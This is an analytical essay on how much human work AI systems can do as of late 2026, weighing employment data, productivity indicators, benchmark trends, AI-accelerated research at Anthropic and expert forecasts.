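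Both studies are limited as evidence about demand because neither asked people to pay. Someone who prefers a human counsellor at the same price may choose differently when the human costs $150 an hour and has a waiting list. Preferences can also change as people become familiar with AI, particularly if they prefer a human because they believe the AI does worse work. A preference for human company seems less likely to fade, because better work by the AI wouldn't remove the reason for it.

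### Who answers for the result?

Some rules keep a person in the job regardless of what customers want. US airlines have to fly with at least two pilots. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from using AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. Custom can have the same effect, as it did when the AI manager Luna recommended a dismissal and people reviewed it and carried it out.

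Better AI would weaken the case for some of these rules more than others, because they have different purposes. A rule that protects the public from bad work loses much of its justification once AI has a longer and better safety record than people do. Aviation regulators could in principle decide this on the evidence. Other rules exist so that there is a person to punish. Better AI doesn't meet that need, and neither does a company that guarantees the AI's work, because it can pay damages but can't go to prison.

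Requiring a person to take responsibility for the work also protects fewer jobs than it appears to, because that person may only have to check it. If a licensed engineer can check an AI's bridge design in a tenth of the time it takes to make one, engineers would spend only a tenth as much time on the same number of bridges. If the engineer signs without checking, there is someone to blame when a bridge fails, but the design is no safer.

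### What counts against AI

A lack of skill counts against AI on any economic definition. A robot that can't reliably fit a light bulb, or an agent that gives away the stock, can't do the job as well as a competent worker. On present evidence, AI lacks the skill for most manual jobs considered as a whole, and for some work with people. It no longer lacks the skill for persuasion or for first interviews for routine jobs.

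When customers prefer a human, that usually reflects demand rather than the quality of the work. Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test excludes this preference by design, because the employer doesn't know that the worker is an AI. If customers rate the same reply lower only because it is labelled as AI, the work is no worse, though a business that depends on those customers would still be right to employ people. The exception is work where the customer is paying for the human. Couples still hire string quartets for their weddings, although recordings have been cheaper for a century and contain fewer wrong notes. AI could never meet a definition that included such jobs, which is a reason to report them separately.

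Legal responsibility affects what an AI is allowed to do. It can prevent an employer from using a system that does the work well, and a legislature can change the law quickly without any change in the technology. But a ban also limits the evidence, because an AI that isn't allowed to practise as a therapist can't build up the record that would show whether it should be.

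## How much of the economy's work does AI do now?

If AI could do a job as well as a competent worker at a reasonable price, some employers would already be using it in place of workers, and the results would show up in payrolls, output and AI companies' sales. Economic data are therefore a second kind of evidence about AI's ability, and they cover work that people pay for. But the evidence is indirect, because a legal ban, a high price or a cautious manager can keep a capable system from being used. A small economic effect therefore doesn't prove that AI is incapable of more. Employment can also fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

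### Signs of an economic transformation

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes 12 US statistics that should change if AI were driving explosive growth. As of May 2026, the lab saw no evidence of a transformation in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By July 1, one more had moved to "mild". The ratings on that date, from the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), were as follows.

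| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| None | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |

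To rate an indicator, the researchers simulate how it might have moved if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. A value higher than 80% of the simulations is mild evidence, and one higher than 95% is strong. About two of the 12 indicators should reach "mild" by luck, and five did in May. But an indicator that was already rising before 2019 can rate highly by continuing to rise. Both of the "strong" indicators are continuing long upward trends, so they are weak evidence about the effect of language models.

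Productivity is more informative. If AI took over 5% of all working hours in a year and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 5%, which would be easy to notice. If this happened over three years, the gain would be about 1.7% a year and easier to mistake for ordinary variation. The lab sees no break from recent levels. It is looking for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, so AI could do a useful share of office work without affecting most of these statistics. The lab also leaves out gains that official accounts miss, because nobody regularly estimates them.

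### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs comes from the records of ADP, a company that handles pay for one in six US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to compare employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision, their employment in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. The shortfall came mainly from less hiring, not more departures, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

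The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not a count of lost jobs. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, early-career employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. At those rates, 100 jobs in each group would have become about 88 and 107 by April 2026. 88 is 18% below 107, but more than a third of that gap comes from growth in the least exposed jobs, such as home health aide.

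The gap also affects few workers. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's sample, and 66% of all the jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If young workers were spread across occupations in the same way as other workers, a 19% shortfall would be about 0.9% of all the jobs (0.074 × 0.66 × 0.19), even if AI caused all of it.

The lab used Anthropic's records to separate automating use, in which people delegate a task completely, from assisting use, in which they work on it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations with more automating use, but had no clear relationship with assisting use. This fits with AI replacing some junior work. But it is a correlation, and outsourcing could also explain it, since work that is easy to hand to an AI may also be easy to hand to a contractor.

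The best counter-evidence concerns remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) show that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77). Remote work makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners, so it could reduce junior hiring by itself. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, covering 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

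Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, which also raises doubts about whether AI caused it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar employment patterns by age, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, and that it kept widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. But they report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

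Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching did not change the result. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who takes a shop job after failing to get a programming job counts as employed. On balance, AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but how much is unknown.

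### Which tasks people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many decisions users left to the model. Users left the most when they asked for apps, websites, games and presentations, and the least when they asked for calculations and translations. The model can do all the work even when the rating is low. For example, someone can hand over a whole translation, but the original text leaves the model few choices.

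How much work people delegate to AI also depends on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more than people who chat with it. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about half of use on its website.

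These records show what people asked for, but not whether they used the result. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, and 86% reported working faster. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and people who get little from Claude are less likely to use it regularly.

### What firms report

Anthropic is an extreme case of adoption. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so better hiring doesn't fully explain the gains. But employees weren't assigned the tools at random, and they may have adopted them just as their work was becoming easier to speed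 up.

Jabarian and Henkel's controlled interview experiment avoids that problem. The researchers randomly assigned which applicants got an AI interviewer, so the 12% rise in job offers was very probably due to the AI. But the experiment measured only one step in hiring, and even a precise result for that step can't be scaled up to a firm, let alone an economy.

*The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports an S&P Global survey conducted in November 2025 and published in June 2026. The share of firms saying AI had raised productivity was 40 percentage points larger than the share saying it had lowered it. The same balance for employment was −5 points. It counts firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cut one post counts as much as a firm that cut a thousand. For expected employment changes in 2026, the balance was −13 points among large companies and +3 among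 small ones.

A second S&P survey helps explain why a large reported productivity gain came with only a small change in employment. Only 22% of AI projects aimed to have the AI act without human intervention, and 24% of organisations listed cutting staff as an objective, while 64% listed making processes more efficient.

### Revenue as a measure of work

*The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is 1.7% of the $3 trillion a year that Americans earn in GDPval's 44 occupations. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because OpenAI sells worldwide and has large competitors, and a dollar of AI revenue does not correspond to a dollar of human work.

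The value of the human work that AI replaces is roughly

W = R · w · u · k,

where R is revenue, w is the share of it that comes from paid work, u is the share of that spending that produces something people use, and k is what a person would have charged divided by what the AI charged. Suppose w is 0.6 and u is 0.5. With R at $50 billion, W is $30 billion if k is 2, $150 billion if k is 10 and $750 billion if k is 50. Those are 1%, 5% and 25% of the $3 trillion.

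Revenue understates the work AI does when AI is much cheaper than a person, because a $500 report that AI generates for $5 adds only $5 to revenue. It overstates the work when people pay for personal use, discard the output or spend hours correcting it. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. Some of the rest is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI can also cost more than a person, as it did on OSWorld 2.0. Without good estimates of k, we can't tell from revenue whether AI does 1% of this work or 10%.

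### Why is the effect smaller than the test scores suggest?

One explanation is that the systems are not good enough. If so, firms that use AI heavily should still be correcting most of its work, and people should stop doing each task once models do it well enough. Epoch AI's experience fits both predictions, since it partly automated its basic charts but would have sent back the work that scored 65%. In the second S&P survey, 46% of respondents named accuracy and quality as a limitation of generative AI. Only 16% completely trusted models from outside suppliers, down from 24% in 2023.

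If firms are slow to adapt, those with access to the same models should get very different results, and firms that have changed how they work should get the best ones. There is evidence for this too. People at 58 companies that use Claude told Anthropic in interviews that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. S&P found that only 37% of the past year's AI projects were live and delivering value.

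But Anthropic has reorganised more thoroughly than almost anyone, and people still limit how much its agents get done. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Slow adaptation therefore explains only part of the gap, because even a firm that adapts quickly needs people to direct and check the work.

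Tests may overstate what the models can do. If so, results should get worse when employers set tasks from their own work, as they did at Epoch and on OpenAI's internal research tasks. Hong and colleagues give two reasons why tests might overstate ability: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. This is compatible with the first explanation, since an inflated score can make a system that isn't good enough look ready. Together, the two explanations account for part of the gap.

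Finally, official statistics may lag behind events, in which case faster private data should show a large effect first. ADP's monthly records, which run to June 2026, show no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. It is therefore unlikely that the models of 2023 to 2025 have had a large effect on employment that is missing from official figures only because of a delay. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after June 2026, so the statistics could easily be too late to show their effect.

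Layoff figures could take longer to show an effect of AI on jobs. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the 58 companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. The companies are all customers of one vendor, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

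## Would more of the same training close the gap?

Developers built today's systems mainly by making language models larger, training them on more data and giving them more practice on problems that a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this will keep working. If it does, the remaining weaknesses in learning, judgment and physical work may shrink without any fundamentally new idea. Whether a new idea is needed affects how soon AI could do most jobs, because companies can't schedule a discovery the way they schedule chip purchases.

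### Is anything fundamental missing?

Dwarkesh Patel disputes the five-year forecast of two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. In a May 2025 interview with Patel, they argued that it would hold even if research stalled, because office work is valuable enough for developers to collect the data it requires. On this view, a model doesn't have to learn a job the way a person does, because developers can teach it the tasks in advance.

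Progress since then mostly supports the forecast. The best time horizon has grown from about two hours in August 2025 to about a working week, and published training recipes still follow the familiar sequence, with more reinforcement learning. But the forecast runs until 2030 and depends on good data for every kind of task. Such data is hardest to collect for slow, ambiguous work, where models are also weakest.

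Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks progress needs a new method because models apply what they learn far less broadly than people do. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours practising for programming contests and becomes superb at them, but would probably have a worse career than someone with 100 hours of practice and more general talent. Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning.

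The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra got almost perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, eight weeks after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very badly. That is hard to explain if models can't cope with new situations. But Hong found that the two models with the best general test scores still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, much as Sutskever's comparison would suggest.

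Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models". A world model predicts how a situation would change after each possible action, so that a system can plan. LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes:

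16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. Rich Sutton reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a system should learn from the results of its own actions.

LeCun's argument fits the trouble robots still have with household tasks, but it is weaker for desk jobs, where much of what a worker sees is text. Another of his arguments, that errors compound as a response gets longer, has held up badly. If a model has a chance e of making a fatal error at each token, a response of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. Yet Anthropic's agents wrote about 2 billion tokens while producing a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formula assumes that errors are permanent,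 but the agents could find and repair theirs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If current methods were running out, progress on tests should be slowing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, using a logistic curve like the one behind METR's time horizons:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply benchmark scores rise with ability. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score on this scale is meaningful only relative to other scores.

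| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Starting from o1-mini and rising at 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 167 in November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 about half a year ahead of the trend. Mantell and Stewart caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point, though GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its score soon afterwards.

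Progress has therefore not slowed, but much of its speed came from a change of method. At 6 points a year, going from 137 to 174 would have taken about six years instead of two. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored five points lower than o1, which had come out two months earlier. Douglas and Bricken can cite two years of steady gains from reasoning training, and Sutskever can respond that those gains began with a new idea.

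The index also depends on which tests go into it. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose correctness is hard to verify. It wanted more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

### Can we extrapolate to most remote work?

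The Remote Labor Index, with its freelance projects, is closer to paid work. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A percentage can't rise at a constant speed forever, so forecasters often use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the two results are

log(0.025/0.975) = −3.66 and log(0.158/0.842) = −1.67.

The log-odds rose by 1.99, or about 0.249 a month. If they kept rising at that pace, AI would complete 50% of the projects (log-odds of 0) after another 1.67/0.249 = 6.7 months, by early 2027, and 95% (log-odds of 2.94) after about 18.5 months, by early 2028.

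These dates are not a sound forecast, because many curves pass through two points. A straight line through the percentages themselves would reach 50% after 21 months and 95% after four years.

The Center for AI Safety also improved the testing conditions for the later agents. If those changes alone would have raised the first result from 2.5% to 5%, the models themselves would account for an increase of only 1.27, and at that rate reaching 95% would take 29 months.

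The remaining projects may be harder in a way that the curve doesn't reflect. If a fifth of all the projects need skills that current training doesn't teach, the rate would level off at 80% or below until developers found a way to teach those skills. The rate could also jump, because many of the projects need 3D software, and a model that learned to use it well might complete a lot of them at once.

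Some records of real work show slower growth. Naam found that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

### Could AI research speed up everything else?

AI research is only one occupation, but AI that did it well could help find whatever is missing, such as a way to learn on the job or to train robots with less data. The resulting models would be better researchers and could speed up research further. AI might therefore remain poor at many jobs until shortly before it could do most of them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

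Suppose the remaining problems would take 12 years to solve at the old pace. If the pace doubled and stayed there, they would take six years. If it doubled again after two years, they would take four years in total.

Measuring the effect of AI on research has been difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people AI helped most were probably among those who declined, so the results likely understated its benefit.

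Comparing two AI models avoids this problem, because every participant gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them each eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

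That is a large gain from models released only four months apart. But this was a pilot on a single task, where people had a number to improve and got quick feedback. They might gain much less when they have to choose a research question or interpret an ambiguous result.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

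The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

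Estimates within Anthropic varied widely. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some employees put the speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Another explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread. According to a comment posted there after METR's assessment, OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

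If so, the acceleration could be a one-time increase in speed, which would be much weaker evidence for a feedback loop. The 1.4 figure for all developers fits this explanation. METR also thinks that factors other than AI helped in late 2025, but it had private evidence that nostalgebraist lacked.

No one's argument in this dispute depends on AI already doing the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

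### What could limit the speed-up?

Writing code faster doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) calculates what the figure could mean. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is proportional to

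(code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

Eight times as much code then makes them 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive. Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, because AI may write longer programs than necessary or programs of little use. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Research also needs computers to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

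pace of research = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as fast multiplies the pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. They would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace, and making them ten times as fast would multiply it by only 3.5. The exponents are estimates, but the formula shows why large productivity gains can produce only a modest acceleration.

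In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what it would mean if AI made staff four times as fast at every activity, including meetings and thinking. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speed-up would make research about 2.1 times as fast. Its author thought a speed-up this large was very unlikely, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were real.

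More computing power can make up for some of this, but its growth is hard to sustain. New AI computing capacity has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would bring it to more than $2.5 trillion a year.

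Experiments also take time. If waiting for results takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes at most 2.5 times as fast. Models that choose experiments well can reduce the waiting, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on tasks with quick feedback. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the coming year.

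Other jobs add delays that faster AI research can't remove. If a model's training depends on whether a new employee worked out after a year, that result takes a year to arrive. Running thousands of copies at once produces more results, but doesn't make any one of them arrive sooner. Physical work also requires robots, and building them takes factories as well as software. The feedback argument is therefore strongest for desk work with plenty of data, and weaker for work that depends on slow results or physical machines.

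### What do forecasters expect?

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

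The 69-year difference is hard to justify, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation made up of those tasks. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. People may imagine particular technical problems when asked about tasks, and whole professions when asked about occupations. The forecasts were also unstable, since the date for all tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

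Those answers came before reasoning models and say little about what the same researchers would expect now. More recent forecasts often concern narrower events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI learns white-collar work on the job as well as a human | 50% by 2032 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | Best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026 | Median of 24 hours |
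| Ajeya Cotra, March 2026 | The same | More than 100 hours |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | AI doubles the overall pace of research at Anthropic | Could happen within about a year |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has inside knowledge but also a financial interest in the company's success. None of these forecasts gives a date for AI that can do every job. An AI could build its successors before it could run a café, and a system that learned desk work quickly might still be unable to repair a roof.

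Such estimates can become outdated quickly. In January, the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours because progress might have accelerated, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already close to that 80th percentile. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 85 hours by the end of December, much closer to Cotra's March guess than to the January one.

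Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, the length of tasks AI can complete grows rapidly, leading to superhuman AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario implied task lengths more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The two errors are compatible because Cotra underestimated progress on software tasks with clear goals, while Naam's comparison concerns messier work inside companies.
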